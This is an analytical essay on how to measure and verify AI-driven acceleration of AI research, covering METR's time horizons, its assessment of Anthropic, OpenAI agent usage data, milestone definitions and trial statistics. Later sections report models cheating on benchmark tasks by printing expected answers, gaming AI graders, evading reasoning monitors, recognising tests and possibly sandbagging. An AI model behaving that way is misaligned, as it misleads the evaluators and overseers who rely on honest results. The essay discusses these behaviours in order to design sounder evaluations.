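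Some of the tasks that researchers assign are too vague to complete or have no solution, and sometimes the agent's tools break. These problems greatly lower the measured 80% horizon. Suppose that 10% of tasks are impossible regardless of the agent's ability. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent must then succeed on 89% of the rest. With the typical slope of METR's curve, its measured 80% horizon would be less than half the true one. If 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would barely reach 80%. Naam's 16-minute figure already includes a correction for this, and he says that uncertainty about the size of the correction doesn't change his conclusions much.

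The speed of experts could explain more of the gap. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates assume their own researchers' speed, a job that METR would count as two and a half hours might appear in their data as 15 minutes. Dividing Naam's ratios by ten leaves gaps of about three and four, which untidy real work could plausibly explain. But ten is the top of the range, and the factor would be smaller for work that is new even to OpenAI's researchers. Adjusting for expert speed also doesn't make an agent more useful at OpenAI, where an expert would otherwise do the work.

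Naam's claim about growth depends on the choice of 80%. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's success rates shows this, under the rough assumption that tasks in the two bands take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon from the fitted curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
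| 80% horizon from the fitted curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon barely moves, as Naam found, but the 50% horizon becomes more than two and a half times as long. Agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattens the October curve and holds down the 80% horizon, as happened with Claude Opus 4.5. Fixing the slope instead at its typical value in both months gives a horizon doubling time of three and a half to four months, about the pace METR reports for its newest task suite.

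Two success rates per month are not enough to choose between these readings. The 80% horizons lie far below two hours, where the calculation has no data, so the close match with Naam's corrected 16 minutes is partly luck. Still, the raw rates rose substantially, with the odds of success roughly tripling in seven months. OpenAI's data support Naam's claims that autonomy is far below what the benchmark horizons suggest and that dependable autonomy is growing slowly. They give little support to the broader idea that benchmark progress no longer carries over to real research.

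The mix of work also helps explain why 80% success is so far off. Agents complete 79% of monitoring jobs but only 25% of jobs on serving code. The average across such different kinds of work can reach 80% only on tasks short enough that agents rarely fail at any kind. For a researcher who delegates only monitoring and technical questions, agents already succeed nearly four times in five, so the 16-minute figure would be of little use.

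A change of method could also distort the trend. Naam notes that OpenAI's November report used an updated methodology and a longer series than its September report. If someone compares a July value from the September report with an October value from the November report, the difference may come from the new method rather than a change in the agents. The rise from 23% to 46% avoids the most obvious form of this error because both figures come from the November report.

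### METR inside Anthropic

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR instead looked at how fast the whole company improves its models, with people and AI working together, and tried to work out how much of that speed comes from the AI.

For 11 weeks, METR's researchers had access to Anthropic material that outsiders almost never see. According to the passages thezvi quotes, it included unreleased models' benchmark scores, records of how efficiently the company trains them, staff surveys, and figures for computing power, headcount, amount of code and spending on agents. The researchers also interviewed about 15 key employees and met frequently with two of the company's specialists in measuring acceleration. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose that material had been redacted and whether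 its findings depended on it.

METR has some independence from the companies it studies. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR was also willing to contradict Anthropic, concluding that the company's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

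The main measurement is the 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's benchmark index (interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of the models behind the estimate were unreleased and finished training between July and October. The estimate is uncertain because it covers a single year and relies on so few models, and the next two or three models could change it considerably.

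The index consists mostly of tasks that are easy to verify, so a company that doubles its rate of improvement on them is not necessarily improving twice as fast at judgment. AI help might even concentrate the gains on checkable tasks. If agents are good at producing practice problems with automatic scoring, researchers can train models on more of them, and the index will rise while weaker areas do not improve. METR limits the claim in its own summary to well-specified tasks for this reason.

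In its report, reprinted in German by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR also gives reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates appeared to have risen again recently, and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' effects outside the laboratory.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by expanding its training compute faster than before. Infobae reports that METR estimates AI accounts for around 80% of the current acceleration, though METR stresses that this number is very uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, other causes alone would have brought the pace to about 1.2 times the old one.

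That split applies to October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. According to thezvi, many of its staff had not expected to find much acceleration, so they were not trying to confirm what they already believed.

Anthropic's employees gave far higher numbers. The Indian Express reports that in interviews and informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, employees had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. (Infobae describes 12 as the upper end of the answers rather than the average.) METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the company faster by the same factor.

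In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a similar survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and how they were framed. It also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. The obvious example is the open-source developers who felt faster with AI when it was slowing them down.

Employees could honestly and accurately answer 12 even if their company had only doubled its pace. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, all the work together would take about half as long. Employees who think mainly of the first part would report 12. Some may also count projects they would never have attempted without AI, which add value but don't make the old work faster.

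OpenAI asked 101 people in its research division what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. If a team's output were proportional to its size, someone willing to give up 40% of the team would believe that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. A twelvefold gain would justify giving up 11 people out of 12. The two companies use different models, so their answers are only loosely comparable, but people seem to express much more modest beliefs when they have to imagine a loss than when they are asked for a multiplier. These answers are still opinions, and people may have been willing to give up more partly to avoid changing how everyone works for three months.

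Another way to estimate the gains is to count code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, argues that, given this increase, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

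A weak point in the argument is its assumption that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. In Demirer and colleagues' study of GitHub developers, those who adopted agents that work alongside them changed more than eight times as many lines of code but made only 20% more releases. Anthropic's researchers may waste less code than the average GitHub user, since they have to run what they write, but a count of lines doesn't show that they do.

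The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a rival account. According to Naam's summary of their analysis, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic, and it is still unclear how much of the gain came from AI. METR's finding does not refute this, because it covers only training compute, and a company can also hire more people, buy more data or devote more computing power to experiments. METR saw figures on several of these other inputs, but readers of the public report can't repeat the calculation that led METR to 80%.

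Part of the disagreement may be about labels. Running agents costs money, so heavier use of AI also increases spending. By OpenAI's figures, its median researcher used $1,500 worth of agents a day in September and $2,400 worth a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay. If a company spends ten times as much on agents and its progress doubles, an economist might attribute the gain to spending and METR might attribute the same gain to AI.

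Gains from using more agents will last only as long as the company can keep paying for more of them, and they will shrink if each additional agent is less useful than the last. Gains from better agents could compound, because each new model would help build its successor. It is hard to separate the two using one year of data on progress and spending at Anthropic alone, because its models and its use of them improved together.

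Naam adds a simpler explanation for part of the speed-up. He argues from the public record that Anthropic started behind the leading companies and was catching up. Reproducing an advance that a rival has shown to be possible is generally easier than making a new one. Catching up would explain a fast year at Anthropic even if the field as a whole did not accelerate, and it fits the much steadier trend among public models. It explains less of the recent progress if, as METR reports, the gains continued in models that Anthropic had not yet released, though outsiders cannot compare those models with its rivals' unreleased ones.

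Outsiders can't settle any of this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, which was originally about 100 pages long. Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepts that the redactions make METR's findings harder to check. He argued that helping other developers go faster would also increase the risks METR is worried about, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

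His reason is serious, particularly for anyone who thinks the pace is already dangerous. But publishing the hidden evidence would not necessarily settle the matter. METR says that much of it allows several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are both very unsure how to combine them. Someone could in principle recompute the scores behind the 1.9, whereas the 80% is a judgment by informed people who can't share everything they have seen.

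### How weak autonomy and fast progress fit together

An agent that finishes fewer than half of its tasks alone can still double a researcher's speed. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work take 40 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher has to do the whole task by hand after every failure, the expected time is 2 hours and 17 minutes, a saving of about a quarter. If in another 30% of cases the agent makes mistakes that the researcher can fix in 20 minutes, the expected time drops to 89 minutes, just under half of the three hours.

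This agent would score 46% on a measure of autonomy in both cases. The gain comes from failures that a person can fix with little effort, and a score for unassisted work counts these the same as failures that a person can't fix. The interventions that Fortune describes suggest that such fixes are common at OpenAI. Anthropic employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing on its own, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

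The benefit depends on the type of work. At the 25% success rate for inference and serving code, and with no failed attempts worth fixing, the same calculation gives 2 hours and 55 minutes for the three-hour task. A researcher who mostly writes such code might gain almost nothing, while a colleague who mostly watches training runs could leave much of the job to an agent.

Researchers can also do other things while agents run. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once at their busiest. Agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. Working this way makes it worthwhile to hand over tasks even when success is doubtful, if failures are easy to spot, but it also produces much more work to check.

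Fortune reports that several internal teams at OpenAI have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handle much of that work. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in mid-August than at any time since it started counting in January 2025. The company says that more computing power also became available in that period, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents. Running more experiments also doesn't establish that the company learned more from them.

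OpenAI's models provide a weak test of whether agent use speeds up progress. On the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, they have recently improved only about a sixth faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier. That is far from a doubling of the pace, but it does not rule one out, because agent use rose most steeply between May and October 2026, and models that fully benefited from it may not have appeared yet.

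Tasks that agents do badly will also take up a growing share of the researchers' time. OpenAI expects that tasks that are hard to automate could come to limit progress, and names computing power as another possible constraint. If decisions that AI can't help with take up 30% of research time, research can become at most 3.3 times as fast, however good the agents are at everything else. METR's judgment tasks are directly relevant to this limit, even though agents rarely have to design an evaluation from scratch in their daily work at these companies.

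OpenAI staff say that people still come up with most of the ideas behind its models. The staff responsible for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, attributed every central idea in GPT-6 Astra to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that Codex had identified key insights. Another had the main idea alone but found that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff working on later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

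These are recollections by a few people, who may not remember exactly where an idea came from. But the recollections describe progress that neither a test score nor a count of completed tasks would capture, because Codex did not finish anything by itself and the researcher kept control throughout. One researcher told OpenAI that people were still better at recognising which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last long.

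## Defining and checking milestones for autonomous completion

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that September it announced that it had one. Whether that is true depends on what counts as an intern. A milestone can settle an argument about progress only if people who disagree about AI would agree on whether a system has reached it, so they need to know the test and the pass mark before anyone sees a result.

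### What to fix in advance

Take the claim that an agent can do a day's engineering work alone. Whether it is true depends on seven choices.

| What to fix | Question to answer |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Which jobs count, where do they come from, and who picks them? |
| Human baseline | Is it a day's work for a newcomer or for someone who knows the project? |
| Judge | Do hidden tests, experts, users or another AI decide what counts as done? |
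| Success rate | On what share of the jobs must the agent succeed, and in how many attempts? |
| Help | May anyone clarify the job, correct a mistake or restart a stuck agent? |
| Cost limit | How much money and time may the agent use on each job? |
| Harness | Which tools, memory and instructions does it have, and in which version? |

The harness, the software that runs a model during a test, can alone determine whether the model reaches a milestone. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles when the harness let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard test, which removes that reasoning after every move. If the pass mark were 80%, the model would pass only in the first harness.

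Cost matters just as much. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. If Astra spent $5 on a task, Fable spent $100. Under a $10 limit, Fable would have to run at a cheaper setting, and we couldn't infer its score there from the published comparison. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi suspects that OpenAI's most extreme cost chart shows Fable on its most expensive setting for no good reason.

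The number of attempts an agent gets is easy to overlook. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, the agent has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Somebody then has to recognise the successful attempt, which is a form of help.

### The milestones in use

OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that, under human direction, can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition gives the length of the longest tasks but no success rate, so a few successes on three-day tasks might be enough to meet it. It also doesn't limit how many corrections a person can make, and most of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's data needed at least one.

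OpenAI also made the decision itself. Its success rates come from an AI classifier, use estimates of how long tasks take humans, and exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 50 of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported rate would be 71% (50 of 70), but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). This description might fit an agent that contributed one useful result or one that did the work of the whole research staff. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publish their progress on such automation. That would give outsiders more information, but they would still need to know what a system must do to meet the target.

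OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets another milestone, a High threshold for AI self-improvement, at which the company must meet stricter security standards. A model reaches this threshold when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. The framework specifies the group and year for comparison, but not how to measure the impact or who would estimate what the researchers could do in 2024.

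In November 2026, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra met this threshold and that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the evaluations for this threshold, and thezvi describes five tests. The models had to find out why research experiments had failed, write a faster program for an OpenAI chip, and shorten the training of a small language model. They also had to improve an already trained model within a fixed budget and build models for data-science competitions.

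All five tests have the model do the work itself, while the threshold concerns how much an assistant helps a person, so someone has to judge which scores would be equivalent to giving everyone a mid-career engineer. The tests have changed too. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 listed four self-improvement tests, and only the data-science test, MLE-Bench, remains under the same name, in a revised form. Replacing tests that have become too easy is sensible, but it makes it hard to compare verdicts on models a year apart.

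The date an OpenAI model first reached the threshold is also uncertain. OpenAI found that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached it and calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it has released that does, but an unreleased model could have reached it sooner. Everyone who decides on or oversees safeguards under the framework belongs to OpenAI. A Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

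The Critical threshold is above High, and OpenAI would halt development there until it had specified adequate safeguards. One way to cross it is to achieve a "generational" improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not defined a generation or said how many months are "several". It proposes a halt once METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. This threshold is easier to check in principle, but two working months are about 333 hours, and METR considered its measurements on TH1.1 unreliable above 16 hours.

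Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses several levels of autonomy instead of a single threshold. Its best-known figure is the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, a level Anthropic labels AL4. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. The index defines what kind of control counts, but the share doesn't measure how often Claude succeeds. It can also rise without people handing over any of their work. For example, if people lead 99 projects and Claude leads one, Claude's share rises to 26% when it leads another 34 small projects that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

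A dispute over a different Anthropic threshold shows how much the verdict depends on who decides. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote after METR's November report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model did not trigger the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objects sharply to this decision and thinks no one could make it with confidence after METR had estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up.

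However, the two sides were partly talking about different models. According to thezvi, METR's estimate refers to a newer internal model, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the previous one. A threshold for a company's pace needs a rule for which model to count, and the rule has to cover models that the company uses but doesn't sell. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of where it stands against its policy. That analysis would explain the decision, but Anthropic would still be the one making it.

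The AI Futures Project uses its milestones for forecasting. Its "automated coder" is an AI that could take over all the coding at a leading AI company. The next milestones, as thezvi explains, are a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. After METR's report, the forecaster Eli Lifland moved his median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

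These definitions specify how much human help is allowed, since people must have become unnecessary for the work, but they don't provide a test that an outsider could run. A company could check whether it has an automated coder by forbidding its staff to write or correct code for a few months and seeing whether progress slows, but few companies would want to. The forecasters will probably have to rely on indirect evidence, and they could disagree even afterward about whether the milestone had been reached.

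The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, has a question about AI reaching 80% success on eight-hour tasks. The question specifies both a success rate and a task length, but the answer can still depend on how someone calculates the 80%. METR's November update put the best 50% horizon at about 40 hours. With the typical slope of METR's curve, that implies 80% success at about eight hours, so AI would just have met the milestone. The flatter curves that METR fitted to some recent models would put 80% success at only about four hours for the same 50% horizon.

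Counting successes on a stated set of eight-hour tasks would avoid this problem. Relying on METR's chart has another drawback. METR has limited capacity and may skip some models, so there could be no figure for the best model on the question's closing date.

### How many tasks a claim needs

Suppose a milestone requires a success rate of at least 80%, and an agent solves 36 of 40 tasks. Its score is 90%, but it might have done worse on 40 other tasks from the same source. The Wilson interval, a standard method for percentages, gives a range of true success rates that are compatible with the result:

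(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 36 successes in 40 tasks, the interval runs from about 77% to 96%. It includes rates below 80%, so the result does not establish a success rate of at least 80%. With 90 successes in 100 tasks, the observed rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 83% to 94%, which is enough to establish the claim.

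An agent whose true success rate is above the threshold can still easily fail a small test. With 40 tasks, it needs 37 successes to bring the lower confidence limit above 80%, and an agent with a true rate of 90% will reach that only 42% of the time. With 100 tasks, it needs 88 successes, which the same agent will reach about 80% of the time. METR's TH1.1 suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so an agent would have to solve 30 of them to establish 80% success at that length.

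Repeating runs of the same tasks adds less information than adding new tasks. Six runs on each of 40 tasks give 240 results, but if the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.7, those results carry about as much information as 53 independent ones, and a 90% score would still not establish the claim. Repeated runs do show whether an agent can complete a given task reliably or just got lucky.

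A company can also pass by luck if it tests often enough. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 80% has less than a 3% chance of passing either test. But if a company tries ten such agents, each on 100 fresh tasks, the chance that at least one passes is more than one in five. The organization running the test therefore has to publish every attempt, including the failures.

### One model, three time horizons

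An agent can also pass without doing the job. For example, it might find the expected answers on the computer and write a program that prints them. METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 shows how much the scoring of such runs can matter. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated before.

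| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

The model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks. Its upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

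The scoring rule would have mattered a great deal if the proposal to halt development at a two-month horizon (333 hours) had been in force. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon of 11.3 hours was about 3% of that threshold, but counting its cheating attempts as successes would have put it above 80%.

For a milestone about finished work, cheating should count as failure, because the user doesn't get the work they asked for. In a safety test, the same rule may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. Excluding attempts that involve cheating assumes that the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs overstate its ability.

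A company that has already seen the results has a reason to prefer 270 hours if it wants to impress customers, or 11.3 hours if it wants to stay below a safety threshold. Choosing a rule in advance prevents the company from picking the figure that suits it. The rule also has to define cheating, which is difficult because some shortcuts are acceptable at work but not on a benchmark. Adapting an existing fix from GitHub saves a developer time, but an agent that does this on a benchmark has looked up the answer instead of working it out.

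### Checking a reported pass

Even a well-specified test needs checks on what happened during it. The simplest is to use private tasks created after the model's training cutoff, so that the developer can't tune the agent to them and the answers aren't in the training data. The new tasks may be easier than the old ones, though, so the testers should also run an older model on them. If that model also scores higher than it did on the old tasks, the new ones are probably easier.

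Experts should then review the passes, because test suites let through faulty work. Suppose an agent passes 90 of 100 tasks, and experts review a random 30 of the passes and find three unusable. The estimated success rate falls to 81%. But with only 30 reviews, the true share of bad passes could be anywhere from about 4% to 26%, which puts the success rate between 67% and 87%. To support a claim of at least 80%, the experts would have to review many more of the passes, and with only 90 they might as well review them all.

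An AI judge could filter out the obvious failures more cheaply. Giving the judge the final decision is riskier because GPT-6.2 Astra, in thezvi's impression, is very good at doing what an AI grader will reward, even when the user wanted something else.

Cheating is becoming harder to detect. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, which helps when a model writes down what it is about to do. But the system card that thezvi quotes reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, and that it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Testers therefore need records of which files the agent opened, what it changed and what it sent over the network, and they can't assume that an agent didn't cheat just because they found no evidence of it.

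A model that recognises a test might also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework calls for testing methods that overcome this or, without them, a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. Failing a milestone is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than passing honestly is that it has the ability, at least where the model might have a reason to hide it.

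The last check is to compare the result with real use. A horizon of 40 hours and a typical slope imply about 84% success on tasks that take a person a little under six hours, but in October OpenAI's agents completed 35% of their four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. Much of this gap may have the same causes as the one Naam found, but the milestone would still have been a very poor forecast for that workplace. Testers can make the comparison fairer by stating beforehand which real jobs the test should predict and how much the two success rates may differ.

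### An illustrative milestone for engineering work

The following hypothetical milestone restates the claim about a day's engineering work in a form that people could check.

| What to fix | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | An agent can do a day's maintenance work on established software, alone, at least 80% of the time |
| Tasks | 200 issues, one from each of 200 private projects at least three years old, all from after the model's training data ends. A random draw gives 150 to the agent and keeps 50 for comparison |
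| Human baseline | For each issue, a developer on the project recorded six to ten hours of work on a fix that the project accepted |
| Judge | Three developers from the project who have not seen the accepted fix. The agent succeeds if its change passes the project's tests and at least two of them would merge it as it stands |
| Check on the judges | For the 50 comparison issues, the reviewers get the human fix without being told. The test counts only if they accept at least 45 |
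| Success rate | At least 130 of 150, with one attempt per issue |
| Help | None after the start. The agent gets the issue and the project's files, and cannot ask questions |
| Cost limit | $300 at public prices and 24 hours per issue. Going over either limit is a failure |
| Harness | One version, which the developer of the agent registers before the draw and may not change |
| Cheating | Obtaining the human fix or changing the tests is a failure, even if the agent's change works. Testers inspect the file and network records of every run |
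| Later check | Six months later, testers run the tests that each project has since added for the same code. If a developer confirms a serious fault in the agent's change, that success becomes a failure |
| Who decides | An independent organization, which keeps the tasks secret and publishes every attempt, passed or failed |

The pass mark is 130 successes in 150 attempts, the fewest for which the lower limit of the Wilson interval is above 80%. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would pass more than nine times in ten. Taking one issue from each project keeps a single unusual codebase from deciding the result.

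The human baseline is someone who knows the project, so the agent has to do what the people it would work for consider a day's work. A company that wanted to know whether agents could replace a freelancer would use a newcomer's time instead, and should expect the agent to reach the milestone earlier. The $300 limit is slightly less than half the cost of eight hours of work at $80 an hour.

If each reviewer spends half an hour on each of the 200 changes, the reviews take 300 hours and cost $24,000 at the same hourly rate. The agent's runs cost at most $45,000.

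## Defining and checking milestones for practical assistance

A milestone for practical assistance has to compare how people do on similar jobs with and without AI. The engineering milestone doesn't need this comparison, though it does rely on people to set the length of the jobs and judge the results. If developers fix 90% of their bugs with an assistant, they might have fixed 90% without it. The pass mark therefore has to apply to the result with AI minus the result without it (or, for working time, to the ratio of the two).

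This difference holds only for particular people, tasks, tools and ways of using them. In Chen and Chan's study of creative work, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, non-experts came closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their writing. When the model did most of the writing, experts did worse, because its draft anchored them. A milestone that specified only the model and the type of work could be met or missed depending on how participants used the model.

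Even a sound result soon goes out of date. The 90th-percentile researcher at OpenAI used about $23,000 worth of agents a day in October 2026, slightly more than twice the September amount, so a six-month trial there would average over several quite different ways of working.

People's performance without AI can change too. If a job takes 60 minutes by hand and 48 with AI, the saving is 20%. If people then get out of practice and need 75 minutes by hand, the saving grows to 36% even though the AI is no better. A developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

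### Outcomes that can carry a pass mark

| Outcome | Possible pass mark | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | At least 20% less of the person's own time | People lower their standards, or colleagues do the repairs |
| Success rate | At least 15 points more tasks solved | The organizers pick tasks just beyond people's unaided reach |
| Quality, judged blind | Reviewers prefer the AI-assisted result in at least 60% of pairs | Length and polish win, or the style reveals the AI |
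| New work | Staff finish a quarter of the projects on a list of wanted but unstaffed work | People finish things that nobody needs |
| Errors missed | Fewer than 3 extra serious faults per 100 finished tasks | Faults appear after the trial ends |
| Skill kept | Unaided test scores hold up as well as in a group without AI | The trial is too short for skills to fade |

Working time is a suitable measure for jobs that people would do anyway, but it means little unless quality stays the same. Some developers in METR's second trial said they wrote different amounts of documentation and tests depending on whether they had AI. The measure should also include other people's time. NDTV Profit's *AI Saves Workers Nearly An Hour A Day On Average* mentions research from Harvard and Stanford on "workslop", AI-made work that looks good but does not advance the task. If the sender saves an hour but the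 recipient spends an hour sorting out the work, the company saves no time.

The same gain in success rate removes a larger share of failures when the starting rate is higher. Going from 40% to 55% removes a quarter of the failures, while going from 80% to 95% removes three quarters.

Work that wouldn't have been done without AI is the hardest outcome to value, because counting the hours it would have taken by hand overstates the benefit. METR gives the example of an interactive dashboard that researchers build quickly with AI but that isn't very important to their project. A manager could avoid this overestimate by listing the unstaffed projects worth doing, and the value of each, before anyone gets the tool.

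Measuring rare errors requires large trials. If 5% of finished tasks normally contain a serious fault, a trial needs about 830 tasks in each group to have a good chance of ruling out a rise to 8%. Researchers can instead plant known faults in the AI's suggestions and count how many of the faults participants catch. This takes fewer tasks, but participants who suspect that faults were planted will check more carefully than usual.

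Tests of skill need a comparison group because people improve with practice. Suppose AI users' average score on an unaided test rises from 70 to 74 during a trial, while the average for people who worked without AI rises from 70 to 80. The comparison suggests that the AI users learned less than they would have without AI, which their 4-point gain alone would not show.

### When people refuse to work without AI

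In METR's second trial, some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks because they did not want to work without AI. Researchers can reduce this problem in several ways, and METR has used or proposed some of them.

One way to limit developers' selection of tasks is to fix the list before tasks are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. METR did this in both trials, but the developers decided which tasks to submit, so they could still leave some out. They would have less control over the selection if the head of the project chose the tasks, or if the trial included every open issue of a certain size. METR is also considering giving developers a fixed task to do with or without AI. That prevents them from selecting tasks, but the work may be unfamiliar, and agents have an advantage on unfamiliar code.

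Developers can also leave a task unfinished after it is randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. If they give up mainly on long tasks assigned to be done without AI, the completed tasks will make unaided work look faster than it is. The analysis should therefore include unfinished tasks, for example by recording their duration as a preset time limit.

Better pay would persuade more people to accept the no-AI condition. METR proposes shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, since people may tolerate two weeks of inconvenience more readily than several months. Hourly pay should be the same in both conditions, because a bonus for unaided tasks could also change how fast people do them.

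Reducing the share of unaided work also helps. If only one task in ten is done without AI, a trial that would have needed 200 unaided tasks needs about 110. The developers then have to complete about 1,000 tasks with AI instead of 200, but they would probably have done much of that work anyway.

Researchers can take screen recordings of a random sample of those tasks and use them to correct the developers' own reports of how long the rest took. Recordings are especially useful when a developer runs several agents at once, because they show which task had the developer's attention.

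METR is also considering assigning each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. Developers could then no longer hold back a task because it might be assigned to the wrong group. But those who most dislike working without AI would have more reason not to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

Another advantage of assigning whole teams is that the study includes reviewers, who may have more work when their colleagues produce more code. Alternatively, a team could work with AI in some weeks and without it in others, in random order, letting researchers compare the team with itself. The team might save jobs that suit AI for its AI weeks, so someone would have to set each week's work in advance.

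Comparing a newer tool with an older one avoids most refusals, since every participant has AI. Researchers may also be able to hide which model a participant is using, which is impossible when the alternative is no AI. If tasks take 80% of the unaided time with the older tool, and the newer tool cuts that time by 12.5%, they take 70% of the unaided time with the newer tool. This calculation assumes that the 80% figure from an earlier trial still holds. METR's February 2026 list of alternatives includes neither this comparison nor assignment by team or week.

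### How many tasks a trial needs

Working times vary enormously, so researchers usually analyse their logarithms, which makes a 20% saving count equally on short and long jobs. As an illustration, assume a standard deviation of 0.8 in the natural logarithm of working time. About two thirds of tasks would then take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as the typical one. The number of tasks needed in each group is

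n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference between the groups in log time. The 1.96 comes from a 95% confidence interval, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect. A 20% saving multiplies the time by 0.8, so δ is ln(0.8) = −0.223 and each group needs about 200 tasks.

| What the trial should show | True saving | Tasks in each group |
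|---|---|---|
| AI saves some time | 20% | about 200 |
| AI saves some time | 10% | about 900 |
| AI saves more than 20% | 30% | about 560 |
| A new tool is faster than an old one that saves 20% | 30% | about 560 |

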